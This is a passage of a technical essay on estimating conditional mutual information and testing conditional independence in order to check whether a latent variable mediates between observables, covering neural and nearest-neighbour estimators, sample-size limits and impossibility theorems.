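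Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, ran the largest recent comparison. They paired raw images of digits, with 784 pixels each, and 16-dimensional summaries of colour photographs from a trained vision network. The table gives the size of the error in bits for three true values:

| Data | Estimator | True value 0 | True value 0.72 | True value 3.32 |
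| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw digits | MINE | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Raw digits | NWJ, a variant of MINE | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.96 |
| Raw digits | MINDE, conditional | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Photo summaries | Kraskov and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Photo summaries | Weighted nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.72 | 3.32 |
| Photo summaries | MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Photo summaries | MINDE, conditional | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
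| Photo summaries | MINDE, joint | 5.86 | 5.92 | 9.38 |

The weighted nearest-neighbour method has no error when the true value is zero, but everywhere else its error equals the true value, as if it always returned zero. Accuracy at zero is therefore informative only if there is evidence that the estimator can detect dependence in similar data. NWJ has the same problem to a lesser degree on raw digits, where it missed most of the true 0.72 bits, about as much as the shared bit carries.

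Summarizing the images first made the estimates much more accurate. MINE was nearly perfect on the photo summaries, and its error stayed within 0.07 bits when they had 512 dimensions, but Foresti and colleagues report that critic-based methods failed completely on the raw photographs. They found no method that was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions, while diffusion methods worked better with very large amounts of information but tended to overestimate from small samples.

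Tests on text support the same conclusion. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) paired film reviews by whether they were positive or negative and used the internal activations of a Llama-3 language model as the observables. In the case with more shared information, MINE recovered 87% of the true value, InfoNCE recovered 78%, and a flow method that assumes a joint normal distribution recovered 43%. The paper's own method, which models the dependence separately from each observable's distribution, recovered 96%.

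*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested estimators on normally distributed data, digit images and activations from the language model BERT, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. With the paper's batch size of 64, ordinary InfoNCE cannot give estimates above 6 bits. A modified version without that limit came closest to the true values on all three kinds of data.

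### When a high-dimensional estimate can be trusted

Many dimensions are not always a problem. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that what matters is the number of dimensions the dependence occupies. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional observables by passing ten correlated pairs of hidden variables, which shared 4 bits, through random neural networks. The estimates in bits were:

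| Method | 256 rows | 16,384 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfoNCE with their procedure | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| f-DIME, which learns a density ratio | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| LMI, which compresses each observable first | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE, conditional | failed | 131 |

Kraskov and colleagues' method gave estimates between 1 and 2.8 bits when the true mutual information was 4 bits. InfoNCE's estimates were also well below 4 bits when that information was spread over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, even with about 100,000 rows.

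The procedure of Abdelaleem and colleagues has three main steps. First, they stop training the critic when the estimate on held-out rows peaks, and report the estimate on the training rows at that point. Second, they repeat this with larger critics until the estimate stops rising. Third, they split the data into 2 parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, estimate the information in each part, and extrapolate to an infinite sample. If the estimates don't change roughly linearly with the number of parts, they report that estimation has failed.

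The procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of digit images, with one image in each pair rotated and the other covered in noise. The true value was 3.32. The procedure's straight-line check can miss failures, though. On one of the spiral tasks, a small critic gave 1.00 ± 0.06 bits when the true value was 1.47, and the check still passed. A larger critic gave 1.43. The check can show that more rows wouldn't change the estimate much, but not that the critic is good enough.

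Abdelaleem and colleagues consider modest underestimation a minor concern because they want to avoid reporting dependence that isn't there. For a mediation claim, underestimation is the more serious error. The training estimate is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound, so it can't prove that a candidate passes or fails.

Smaller errors also take more rows to detect. Abdelaleem and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of rows needed to detect any dependence in normal data. With ten hidden dimensions, it is one or two rows for 4 bits, about 280 for 0.1 bits and about 3,300 for 0.01 bits. With 100 hidden dimensions, 0.1 bits takes about 33,000 rows. They call these figures optimistic because the formula ignores the extra rows needed to learn how the hidden variables relate to the data.

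### Choosing an estimator

If Λ takes only a few values, the problem splits into ordinary mutual information within groups:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = sum over λ of P(λ) × I(X1;X2 | Λ = λ)

As with counts, the analyst can estimate each group separately. This avoids the chain rule and the problem of redrawing X1 for a continuous Λ, and any estimator in this section will work. Rare values still need enough rows. If the information is 0.02 bits in a group with 90% of the rows and 1.5 bits in the remaining 10%, the mediation error is 0.168 bits, and the small group contributes 0.15 of them.

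The choice of estimator depends mainly on dimension. For up to about ten dimensions in total, Kraskov and colleagues' method is accurate and takes little compute, and its estimates are centred on zero when the latent mediates. Foresti and colleagues got the lowest average error with k = 1, although a larger k gives steadier estimates.

If the data are close to normal, covariances are enough to estimate the errors. For single-number variables, the earlier formula −½ log2(1 − r²) applies. *Efficient Sample-optimal Learning of Gaussian Tree Models* (2024) proves that a number of rows proportional to 1/ε is enough to distinguish an error of zero from one of at least ε. For groups of variables with d1 and d2 dimensions, sampling noise adds about d1 × d2 / (2N) nats to the estimate, where N is the number of rows, by the same chi-squared argument as for counts. For two groups of 50 measurements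 and 10,000 rows, that is about 0.18 bits.

For images, text or network activations, it is better to summarize X1 and X2 with a network trained on other data, then apply InfoNCE or a nearest-neighbour estimator to the summaries. As with coarsening, a clearly positive result is still evidence against the candidate. Λ should not be summarized, because conditioning on a summary of it could raise or lower the error.

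When the mediation error is expected to be near zero, the estimate needs two control runs with the same settings. The first shuffles X1 among rows with the same Λ, which shows what the estimator returns when X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The second adds a weak, known dependence to test whether the estimator detects it. For example, appending a fresh fair bit to X1 and a copy of that bit with 5% flips to X2 raises the true mediation error by 0.714 bits. If the estimate barely moves, a low value for the original data is not evidence of mediation. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a separate bit is easier to detect than dependence spread over thousands of pixels.

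Rounding a continuous Λ also splits the data into groups, but this estimates the mediation error of the rounded latent. With θ rounded to the nearest half, that error was 0.21 bits instead of zero. Finer rounding reduces the excess but leaves fewer rows in each group.

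## What samples cannot establish about information

None of the estimators so far can guarantee that a mediation error is small, and better estimators won't solve the problem. Samples can prove that two observables share some information, but only up to an amount that grows slowly with the sample size. A claim of mediation requires proving that they share little, and samples alone can't prove this if the observables have many possible values.

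### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

Suppose a method takes N samples of (X1, X2) and returns a number that, with probability at least 99%, is no larger than the true mutual information. The method is distribution-free, so this has to hold whatever the distribution is. McAllester and Stratos prove that for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the number is then at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

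with probability at least 96%. For a million samples this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Two articles about the same event might share hundreds of bits, but a million pairs of articles could not guarantee more than about 47 of them. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 6.6 bits.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of X1, so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on that entropy. In their proof, McAllester and Stratos take any distribution with very high entropy and construct a second one with much lower entropy that produces the same kind of sample. With 10,000 samples, the second distribution can keep the probabilities of the 3.4 billion most probable values and spread the remaining probability evenly over the next 3.4 billion. It then has 6.8 billion values, so its entropy is at most 32.7 bits.

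The two distributions differ only in their rare values, which are so improbable that a sample will almost certainly contain none of them twice. As long as none repeats, the sample's fingerprint (how many values appear once, twice and so on) has the same distribution in both cases. A method that is right about the twin must usually return at most 32.7 bits, so it must usually do the same for the original, even if the original has a million bits of entropy.

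A related limit applies to KL divergence. Suppose an analyst knows a distribution P exactly but has only N samples from Q. McAllester and Stratos show that any distribution-free 99% lower bound on D(P‖Q) is at most ln N nats with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 samples, that is 13.3 bits. This time the twin of Q is a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N times the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖mixture) is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of all coming from Q, and then they are indistinguishable from ordinary samples of Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) states the version in which both distributions are known only from samples.

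These results contradict a theorem in the paper that introduced MINE, according to which the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to an error in the theorem's proof, which applied a standard inequality for bounded variables to the critic's scores. It should have applied the inequality to the exponentials of those scores, which have a far larger range.

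These ceilings matter little for rejecting a candidate on mediation. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, an analyst only has to show that the error is above 0.1, and even a small sample allows guaranteed lower bounds far higher than that. Accepting a candidate is harder, because the analyst has to show that the error is no more than 0.1 bits.

### Random pairs that look independent

Draw M values of X1 and M values of X2 at random from some enormous set, so that all of them are different, and pair them up in a list. Now let the true distribution be a uniform choice from this list. Each x1 appears in exactly one pair, so X1 determines X2, and

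I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = log2 M − 0 = log2 M

An analyst who doesn't have the list sees N rows drawn at random from its M entries. There are about N²/2 pairs of rows, and the two rows in a pair are the same entry with probability 1/M, so the chance of any repeat is about N²/(2M). Without a repeat, the rows are N random values of X1 beside N random values of X2, exactly as if the observables were independent.

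With N = 10,000 and M = 10 billion, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%. The true mutual information is 33 bits, but the 99.5% of samples without a repeat contain no evidence of it.

Suppose a method returns a 95% upper limit on mutual information that is valid for every distribution. It must return at least 33 bits for at least 95% of samples from each such list. Averaged over all possible lists, these samples look like independent data except when there is a repeat. So when the observables are independent, the method must also return at least 33 bits about 94.5% of the time. M can be larger than 10 billion, and with M = 10^100 the same argument gives 332 bits. So if the observables can have any number of values, no finite limit is valid. More data doesn't help, because for any N there is a large enough M.

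(The list also gives another proof of the ceiling on lower bounds. If the pairs come from a distribution with 1,000 bits of mutual information, the list itself still has at most log2 M bits, and the samples look the same.)

Suppose each observable in the shared-bit example has 34 bits of noise, and the noise in X2 is an encrypted copy of the noise in X1, with the same key in every row. The mediation error of B is then 34 bits, whereas it would be zero if the noise were independent. The chance that any noise value repeats in 10,000 rows is about 0.3%, so an analyst without the key has practically no way to distinguish encrypted noise from independent noise. Someone who has the key can predict all of X2's noise from X1. If there were only ten bits of noise, each value of X1's noise would appear about ten times, and the analyst would soon notice that it always occurs with the same value of X2's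 noise.

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, give a similar construction in which X2 has only a few values, such as yes and no. They divide the range of X1 into very many narrow bins and assign each bin a value of X2 at random. X1 determines X2 completely, but the two look independent in the sample until two rows land in the same bin. Using an observable with few values therefore limits the size of the hidden dependence (to one bit for yes and no) but does not make it easier to detect.

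Another of their examples confines the dependence to rare rows. Suppose X1 and X2 are files of 8 million random bits each, and once in a million rows X2 is a copy of X1. On average the files share about 8 bits, but a sample of 10,000 rows has only a 1% chance of including a copy. Real collections of documents and images often contain occasional duplicates.

One good predictor of Λ is enough to show that the redundancy error is small. But a small mediation error means that no predictor of X1 could gain much from seeing X2 once it has Λ, and a finite number of predictors that fail to gain can't prove that. The mediation error can't exceed H(X1|Λ), though, so the loss of a model that predicts X1 from Λ gives a crude upper bound on it. The bound is useful when Λ nearly determines X1, but it can never go below the amount of private noise in X1.

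### What the analyst has to assume

For observables with many values, every claim of a small mediation error therefore rests on an assumption about the distribution. Pichler and colleagues point out that such an assumption can't be verified from samples either. If it could, the list of random pairs could also be distinguished from independent data. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the data arose.

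The simplest assumption is that the observables have few possible values. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, calculate how many rows are needed to distinguish zero information from information of at least ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to d/ε when both observables have d possible values, and a number proportional to d^(7/4)/ε is enough when there is also a latent with d values. For d = 100, d^(7/4) is about 3,200, while the full table of probabilities has a million cells. Such a test can therefore support a claim that the error is below ε with far fewer rows than it would take to learn the whole distribution. The assumption fails for images, because even a small photograph has more possible values than the number of rows anyone could collect.

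For continuous data, the usual assumption is smoothness, which rules out distributions made of isolated spikes. Pichler and colleagues prove an error bound for histogram estimates, assuming that the density lies on a known bounded region and its slope never exceeds a known limit. The bound has terms for bin width, random variation, and having too few rows per bin. With two single-number observables between 0 and 1, a slope limit of 10, and a million rows, the bound is smallest at about 280 bins per axis, where it is still about 0.4 bits for the joint entropy alone. They describe the bound as a proof of concept, and other estimators usually do much better in practice.

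High dimensionality is a more basic obstacle. If each variable has range A and the density's smallest feature has size a, Abdelaleem and colleagues estimate that the number of rows must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the total number of dimensions. With ten dimensions and features a tenth of the range, that means far more than 10 billion rows. They need fewer for their own method because they assume the dependence occupies only a few dimensions.

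A stronger assumption is that the data come from a parametric family. If they are jointly normal, the correlations determine every error, and small mediation errors are the easiest to estimate. Foresti and colleagues show that a small mistake Δρ in the correlation changes the mutual information by about ρ/(1 − ρ²) × Δρ nats. A mistake of 0.001 therefore changes it by about 0.00007 bits when the correlation is 0.05, but by about a thousand times as much when the correlation is 0.99. If the family is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too. For example, let X1 be normal with mean zero, and let X2 be X1 with its sign flipped with probability 1/2. Both variables are normal and their correlation is zero, so the normal formula gives zero mutual information, although X1 determines the exact size of X2.

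The last option is to train a flexible model on the data, such as a normalizing flow or a language model, and treat it as the true distribution. The analyst can then compute a mediation error, but it is the error under the model's distribution. If the model has failed to learn the encryption in the shared-bit example, the noise in X1 and X2 will be independent under the model, and B will appear to mediate perfectly.

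Alternatively, the analyst can weaken the claim and say, in terms of usable information, that no predictor in a specified class gains more than a certain amount from X2 once it has Λ. Samples can support this weaker claim if the class is limited enough. The encrypted noise would then count as mediated for every predictor that can't break the encryption.

### Why estimates can still be accurate

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that no method works for every distribution, but a method could still work well on most of the distributions that people encounter. Real observables rarely come from a secret list of random pairs, and any dependence between them usually shows up in many rows.

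McAllester and Stratos make this point about their own limit on guaranteed lower bounds. Their difference-of-entropies estimator has no guarantee, but in the test described earlier it came within about 3 bits of the true value of 153 bits, using 384,000 samples. With that many samples, no guaranteed lower bound can be expected to exceed about 44 bits. The estimator did equally well when its models used a logistic distribution instead of the correct normal one.

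An estimator can also be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value for each distribution as the sample grows. Pichler and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the number of rows needed for a given accuracy depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst never knows whether the sample is large enough. For the list of 10 billion pairs, a few hundred thousand rows would contain several repeats, and each repeated x1 would come with the same x2.

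The worst-case reply is reasonable for data from nature, such as measurements of a gas. It is weaker if someone might have constructed the data to pass the check, or if the data include encrypted or compressed files, because good encryption is designed to make dependence look like noise.

### Having the model instead of samples

Sometimes the observables come from a generative model whose probabilities the analyst can compute, such as a simulator or a network of variables with known conditional probabilities. The mediation error for two observables is then the average over the model's samples of

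log2 [ P(x1,x2|λ) / ( P(x1|λ) × P(x2|λ) ) ]

When the model is known, the only error comes from averaging over a finite number of samples. In the original shared-bit example with a constant latent, 10,000 samples give an average with a standard error of 0.009 bits around the true value of 0.714, however many noise bits there are. With Λ = B, the logarithm is exactly zero in every row. In the encrypted version it is 34 in every row, so a single row reveals a dependence that someone without the model would not detect in 10,000 rows.

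Sampling error can still be serious. Foresti and colleagues note that for some distributions the log-ratio varies so much that its sample average is unreliable even if every value is exact. The files that are copies once in a million rows are an example. Calculating the average directly from the model, where feasible, avoids this problem. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* does this for its 24 noisy measurements, using covariance matrices instead of samples.

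A model's probabilities can be hard to compute even when the model is known. If it generates x from hidden variables z, then P(x) is a sum over every z that could have produced x. In *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) bound log P(x) from both sides by averaging log[P(x,z)/q(z|x)], where q(z|x) is a second distribution that approximates the posterior over z. The average is a lower bound if z is drawn from q and an upper bound if z is drawn from the true posterior. Simulated data provide a posterior sample, namely the z that generated x. Knowing P(x|z) therefore gives both upper and lower bounds on the information between x and z, while methods without it give only lower bounds.

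For a mediation error, one known conditional distribution is enough for an upper bound, since

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2,Λ)

If the analyst can compute P(x1|x2,λ), the last term is an average, and the loss of any predictor of X1 from Λ bounds the other term from above. For example, let X2 be the opening of a text, X1 the continuation that a language model generates, and Λ the topic of the opening. Λ is a function of X2, so P(x1|x2,λ) is the probability that the language model assigns to the continuation. The bound applies to text the model generates, not to human text, and it is loose if the predictor based only on the topic is weak.

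A model's structure is harder to use when the observables are its internal activations. In 2024, a reader of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to find the natural latents in the language model Llama. Wentworth and Lorell answered that people would typically find some internal signal by whatever method they liked and then check whether it satisfies the conditions. The reader then asked whether those checks would be empirical, using statistical independence tests on sampled data, or mechanistic, using the structure of the model. In a Bayes net, the structure already shows which variables are independent given which others. For a network like Llama, the reader thought that empirical checks looked easier, but that robustness against an adversary called for something more mechanistic.

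The random-pairs argument supports that concern, since a hidden dependence can pass any empirical check. But the mechanistic alternative is also difficult, because Llama's weights determine the probability of every text it can generate, while the probability of a particular pattern of activations is a sum over all the texts that produce it. The reply to the reader was that this is "a big open question which we're still figuring out".

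## Why no test of conditional independence works for all distributions

If a mediation error is too hard to estimate, an analyst might settle for testing whether it is zero. Such a test decides whether to reject the hypothesis that two variables U and V are independent given a third variable Z. For mediation, U and V are two observables and Z is the latent. For stochastic redundancy, U is the latent, Z is a single observable, and V is all the other observables.

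The type I error of a test is the probability that it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. Analysts usually cap the type I error at some level α, often 5%, and look for the test with the most power. Rejecting at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data, meets a 5% cap and has a power of 5%. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when Z is continuous, no test that meets the cap for every distribution has more power than random rejection.

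### Hiding the common cause

The theorem covers all distributions in which U, V and Z have a joint probability density. If a test's type I error is at most α for every such distribution with U and V independent given Z, then its power is at most α against every such distribution in which they are dependent given Z. This is true for any sample size, even if all three variables are bounded.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example that contains the main idea of the proof. The example starts with three independent normal variables with variance 1, one of which is Z. Adding the thirtieth decimal digit of Z to each of the other two gives U and V. The digit varies much more than the noise, so U and V have a correlation of 0.89. They are independent given Z, because Z determines the digit and only independent noise is left. But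 ordinary software stores only about 16 significant digits, so in the data U and V would still be strongly dependent given the stored value of Z.

Now suppose the shared digit is independent of Z. The recorded data look exactly the same, but U and V are dependent given Z. Any test that rejects in this case must also reject in the original case, where rejecting is an error.

Any distribution in which U and V are dependent given Z can be changed slightly, in a similar way, to make them independent given Z. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives a simple construction for the case where U, V and Z all lie between 0 and 1. It divides each range into 1,000 intervals, and each interval of Z into a million subintervals, one for every combination of an interval of U and an interval of V. In each row, it moves Z to the subinterval that encodes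 the intervals of U and V, then redraws U and V independently at random within their own intervals. U and V are now independent given Z, because Z determines their intervals and their positions within those intervals are independent. No value has moved by more than 0.001.

If tiny changes in the data rarely affect a test's result, the test rejects the disguised distribution about as often as the original. The disguised distribution satisfies the hypothesis, so the test can reject it at most α of the time, and the original at most about α. A test might also check for one particular encoding, for example by reading the thirtieth digit. Shah and Peters consider many possible encodings and show that the test must miss at least one.

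The original and its disguise can have very different mediation errors. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the range of Z is divided into narrow stripes. U and V are both in the lower half of their ranges when Z is in an even-numbered stripe, and both in the upper half when Z is in an odd-numbered one. Z determines which half they share, so I(U;V|Z) is zero. If a coin flip independent of Z chooses the half instead, I(U;V|Z) is 1 bit. For any given test and sample size, if the stripes are narrow enough, the test rejects conditional independence at almost the same rate in both cases.

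The theorem also rules out useful lower bounds on conditional mutual information when Z is continuous. Suppose a method returned a 95% lower bound that was valid for every distribution. Rejecting conditional independence whenever the bound was positive would then be a valid test at the 5% level, so by the theorem the bound must be zero at least 95% of the time, however large the true value is. The earlier limits for unconditional mutual information still allowed guaranteed lower bounds of tens of bits. With a continuous latent, an analyst who makes no assumptions about the distribution can neither confirm nor refute a claim of mediation.

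### Why ordinary independence is easier

Testing whether U and V are independent, without a Z, does not have this problem. The analyst computes any measure of dependence on the real data, then shuffles V among the rows 999 times and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. If U and V are independent, shuffling does not change the distribution of the data, so the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values. Rejecting independence when the real value is among the 50 highest therefore gives a type I error of at most 5%, for every distribution and sample size. Sutherland proves that, with a suitable measure, a test with this guarantee can also detect every kind of dependence, given enough data.

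To test conditional independence this way, the analyst would have to shuffle V only among rows with the same Z, but if Z is continuous, no two rows have the same Z. Shuffling among rows with similar values is not equivalent, because in the example above, two values of Z that agree to 20 decimal places can still have different thirtieth digits.

### A weaker guarantee

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, their type I error eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows, but the number of rows this takes can depend on the distribution. The t-test for a zero mean has only this guarantee if the analyst assumes only that the variance is finite, yet it eventually detects every nonzero mean. Györfi and Walk claimed a similar result for conditional independence in 2012, but Neykov and colleagues found a gap in the proof.

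No test of conditional independence works for all distributions. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) proved this for tests that use finite-precision measurements, in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, and Sutherland (2026) proved it for all tests. However much data a level-α test gets, its power against some conditionally dependent distributions is arbitrarily close to α.

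The weaker guarantee still allows some power. Sutherland describes a test that estimates the strength of the dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares the estimate with a threshold the analyst chooses. With enough data and α = 5%, the test rejects 5% of the time if there is no dependence, 52.5% of the time if the dependence is half the threshold, and practically always if it is at or above the threshold. This would suit an analyst who tolerates small errors, but nobody can say how much data is enough without knowing the distribution. In the striped example, the sample must be large enough to reveal the stripes.

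### Limiting how fast the distributions change with Z

He et al. doubt that the theorem explains why tests so often fail in practice, because its counterexamples are adversarial. They attribute the failures to errors in estimating how U and V depend on Z. An analyst may therefore be willing to assume that the fine detail of Z contains no hidden information about U and V.

Neykov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the continuity of Z alone. The theorem holds even if U and V have only two values each, as long as Z is continuous, because the distributions of U and V can then change abruptly between neighbouring values of Z. They therefore limit the rate of change by assuming that, for any two values z and z′ of Z, the distributions of U given z and given z′ differ by at most a constant times |z − z′|, and likewise for V.

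With this limit, the analyst can divide Z into bins and test for dependence within each one. Pooling slightly different values of Z creates false dependence, as rounding θ did earlier, but narrow bins keep it small. If the constant is 2 and the bins are 0.05 wide, each distribution changes by at most 0.1 across a bin. The false dependence, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

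For U and V with few values and a single-number Z, Neykov and colleagues prove that the smallest departure from conditional independence that a test can reliably detect is proportional to

N^(−2/5)

where N is the number of rows. They measure the departure by the same sum of differences, between the true distribution and the nearest one with conditional independence. Detecting a departure half as large takes 5.7 times as many rows, and one a tenth as large takes 316 times as many. If Z had only a few values, the factors would be 4 and 100.

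The exponent is the usual one for testing a smooth one-dimensional density. For a d-dimensional density, the usual exponent is −2/(4 + d). If conditional independence follows the same pattern, halving the smallest departure a test can detect takes 256 times as many rows when Z has 12 dimensions.

Boeken and colleagues show that a valid test exists even if only one of the distributions of U and V changes at a limited rate. The analyst has to specify the limit in advance, and Sutherland's proof shows that assuming only continuity is not enough. Boeken and colleagues also point out that the limit is testable, so an analyst can test it together with conditional independence. A rejection then does not show which of the two is false, and a sample too small to reveal the stripes in Sutherland's example gives no reason to reject either.

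In one of their examples, which could easily arise by accident, Z completely explains a correlation of 0.5 between U and V but varies on a very small scale. If Z has a standard deviation of 0.001 and someone saves it to two decimal places, every recorded value is zero, and an exact mediator appears to leave 0.21 bits unexplained.

Knowing the exact distribution of U given Z also makes valid tests possible, because the analyst can redraw U instead of shuffling it.

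### How many rows a discrete Z requires

If Z is discrete, the analyst can shuffle V among the rows with the same value of Z, and the permutation argument still holds. Sutherland proves that some test of this kind is valid at every sample size and detects any conditional dependence given enough data, even if U and V are images.

Such a test can work well even when the corresponding estimate is poor. In the shared-bit example with six noise bits and 10,000 rows, the plug-in estimate of the constant latent's mediation error is 1.58 bits, and shuffling lowers it to 1.23 bits. Neither is close to the true error of 0.714 bits, but each varies by only about 0.01 bits between samples, so the test is practically certain to reject the constant latent.

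The smallest number of rows with which some test reaches a required accuracy is the problem's sample complexity. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, found the first test whose requirement grows more slowly than the number of values of Z. When U and V are binary and Z has L values, distinguishing conditional independence from a departure of at least ε takes a number of rows proportional to

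max( √L / ε², min( L^(7/8) / ε, L^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) )

and no test can do better, apart from a constant factor. With 1,000 times as many values of Z, the test therefore needs at most about 420 times as many rows. It looks at each value of Z that appears at least four times, because four rows are enough for an unbiased estimate of the squared dependence between U and V at that value. It then adds up the estimates, giving more weight to values with more rows. Unlike the plug-in estimate, this sum has no upward bias, so it averages zero when U and V are independent given Z.

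Canonne and colleagues mainly measure departures from conditional independence by differences in probability, which can be small even when the information is large, as with the files that are copies once in a million rows. Seyfried and colleagues measure them by conditional mutual information, as the mediation error does. For common values of Z, their test builds artificial rows by taking U from one row and V from another with the same Z. These rows follow the distribution that the real rows would have if U and V were conditionally independent given Z, so the test only has to check whether the real rows follow it too. Their test needs about 10 to 20 times as many rows when the tolerance is tightened from 0.1 to 0.01 bits, whereas a test adapted from that of Canonne and colleagues could need 100 times as many.

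Suppose Z has b values and the other two variables have a and c, with a at least as large as c. The requirement is the largest of several terms, and in all the cases below the largest is

min( a^(3/4) b^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε, a^(2/3) b^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) )

where ε is in nats. Seyfried and colleagues also prove that no test can need fewer rows than this, up to logarithmic factors. For the shared bit B and a threshold of 0.1 bits, the formula gives:

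| Private noise bits | Values of each observable | Rows to test mediation | Rows to test stochastic redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 190 | 390 |
| 6 | 128 | 3,100 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 50,000 | 1,150,000 |

The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual numbers. Both tests involve the same three variables, but the mediation test conditions on B, which has two values, while the redundancy test conditions on a whole observable. With ten noise bits, the redundancy test therefore needs about 23 times as many samples.

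### Which condition the theorem affects

Mediation conditions on Λ, and valid tests exist when Λ has few values, as it often does. A rejection is good evidence that the mediation error is not exactly zero, but it does not show that the error exceeds the analyst's tolerance. Seyfried and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only when the error is zero or at least ε, so with a threshold of 0.1 bits their test might reject an acceptable latent whose error is 0.02 bits. Failing to reject is weaker evidence, because the test may have had too few rows, and with encrypted noise no realistic number of rows would be enough.

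If Λ is continuous, like the θ behind the 24 measurements, the theorem also applies to mediation. But a continuous latent can have a finite deterministic redundancy error only if each observable narrows it down to a list of separate possible values. Noise in the observables usually prevents that, so most candidates that satisfy deterministic redundancy also allow a valid test of mediation.

Stochastic redundancy conditions on Xj, which may be an image, a recording or a long list of measurements. When Xj is continuous, the theorem applies in full, even if Λ is a single bit. Suppose X1 contains the shared bit B only in its thirtieth decimal place. The stochastic redundancy error from X1 is zero, because X1 determines B. But X1 appears to carry no information about B, while X2 carries 0.714 bits. A test that treats this pattern as a failure of redundancy will wrongly reject B, and a test that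 never treats it that way cannot detect a real failure that produces the same pattern.

The held-out loss of a predictor still gives an upper limit on both versions of the redundancy error, so it is possible to show that the error is small despite the theorem. Checking deterministic redundancy therefore does not require a test of conditional independence.

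## Conditional independence tests in practice

Every common test of conditional independence compares the real data with what the data would look like if the variables were conditionally independent. Some tests shuffle rows, some subtract what Λ predicts and look for dependence in the remainder, and some draw new values from a known distribution. The steps below are for mediation, but the same tests work for stochastic redundancy with the variables in the roles described in the previous section.

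### Shuffling within groups

If Λ has few values, an analyst can use the shuffle from the previous section, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the local permutation test. If b of the B shuffles show at least as much dependence as the real rows, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The test rejects if the p-value is at most α. It assumes only that the rows are independent draws from one distribution.

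For a continuous Λ, a common workaround is to shuffle within bins of similar values. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that this loses the guarantee.

Binning can lose enough information about a latent variable that a test rejects a perfect mediator. Let X1 and X2 be the averages of the two groups of 12 measurements of θ from earlier, so that θ mediates exactly. Within bins of θ half a unit wide, the two averages still have a correlation of about 0.5, and a test with 100 rows will almost always reject θ. Bins a tenth of a unit wide reduce the correlation to about 0.04, which takes several thousand rows to detect, but a typical bin then contains only two or three of the 100 rows.

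Rounding the data before the analyst receives them has a similar effect. In the simulations in *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025), standard tests that did not account for the rounding had much higher false rejection rates than two tests that did.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the power of most tests drops sharply as the number of conditioning variables grows, which is a problem for latents with many components. Tables of counts become sparse, and a test based on linear correlations loses one effective row per component. With 200 rows, going from 1 component to 100 reduces such a test's power about as much as discarding half the data.

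### Multiplying residuals

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters replaces shuffling with regression, so it can handle a continuous Λ. For single-number observables, the steps are:

1. Predict X1 from Λ, and separately X2 from Λ, with any regression method.
2. In each row, subtract the predictions from the real values and multiply the two residuals.
3. Compute T = √N × (mean of the products) / (standard deviation of the products).
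4. At the 5% level, reject if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If Λ mediates and the predictions are right, the products average to zero and T is approximately standard normal. If both predictions are wrong in the same places, the products of their errors don't average to zero. Shah and Peters show that, under mild further conditions, the test is still valid in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N.

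More data makes the test worse unless the regressions improve too. Suppose the residuals have variance 1 and each regression has a mean squared error of 0.01. With 10,000 rows, the regression errors can shift T by up to 1, which raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 17%. With 40,000 rows and equally accurate regressions, the shift can reach 2 and the rate 52%.

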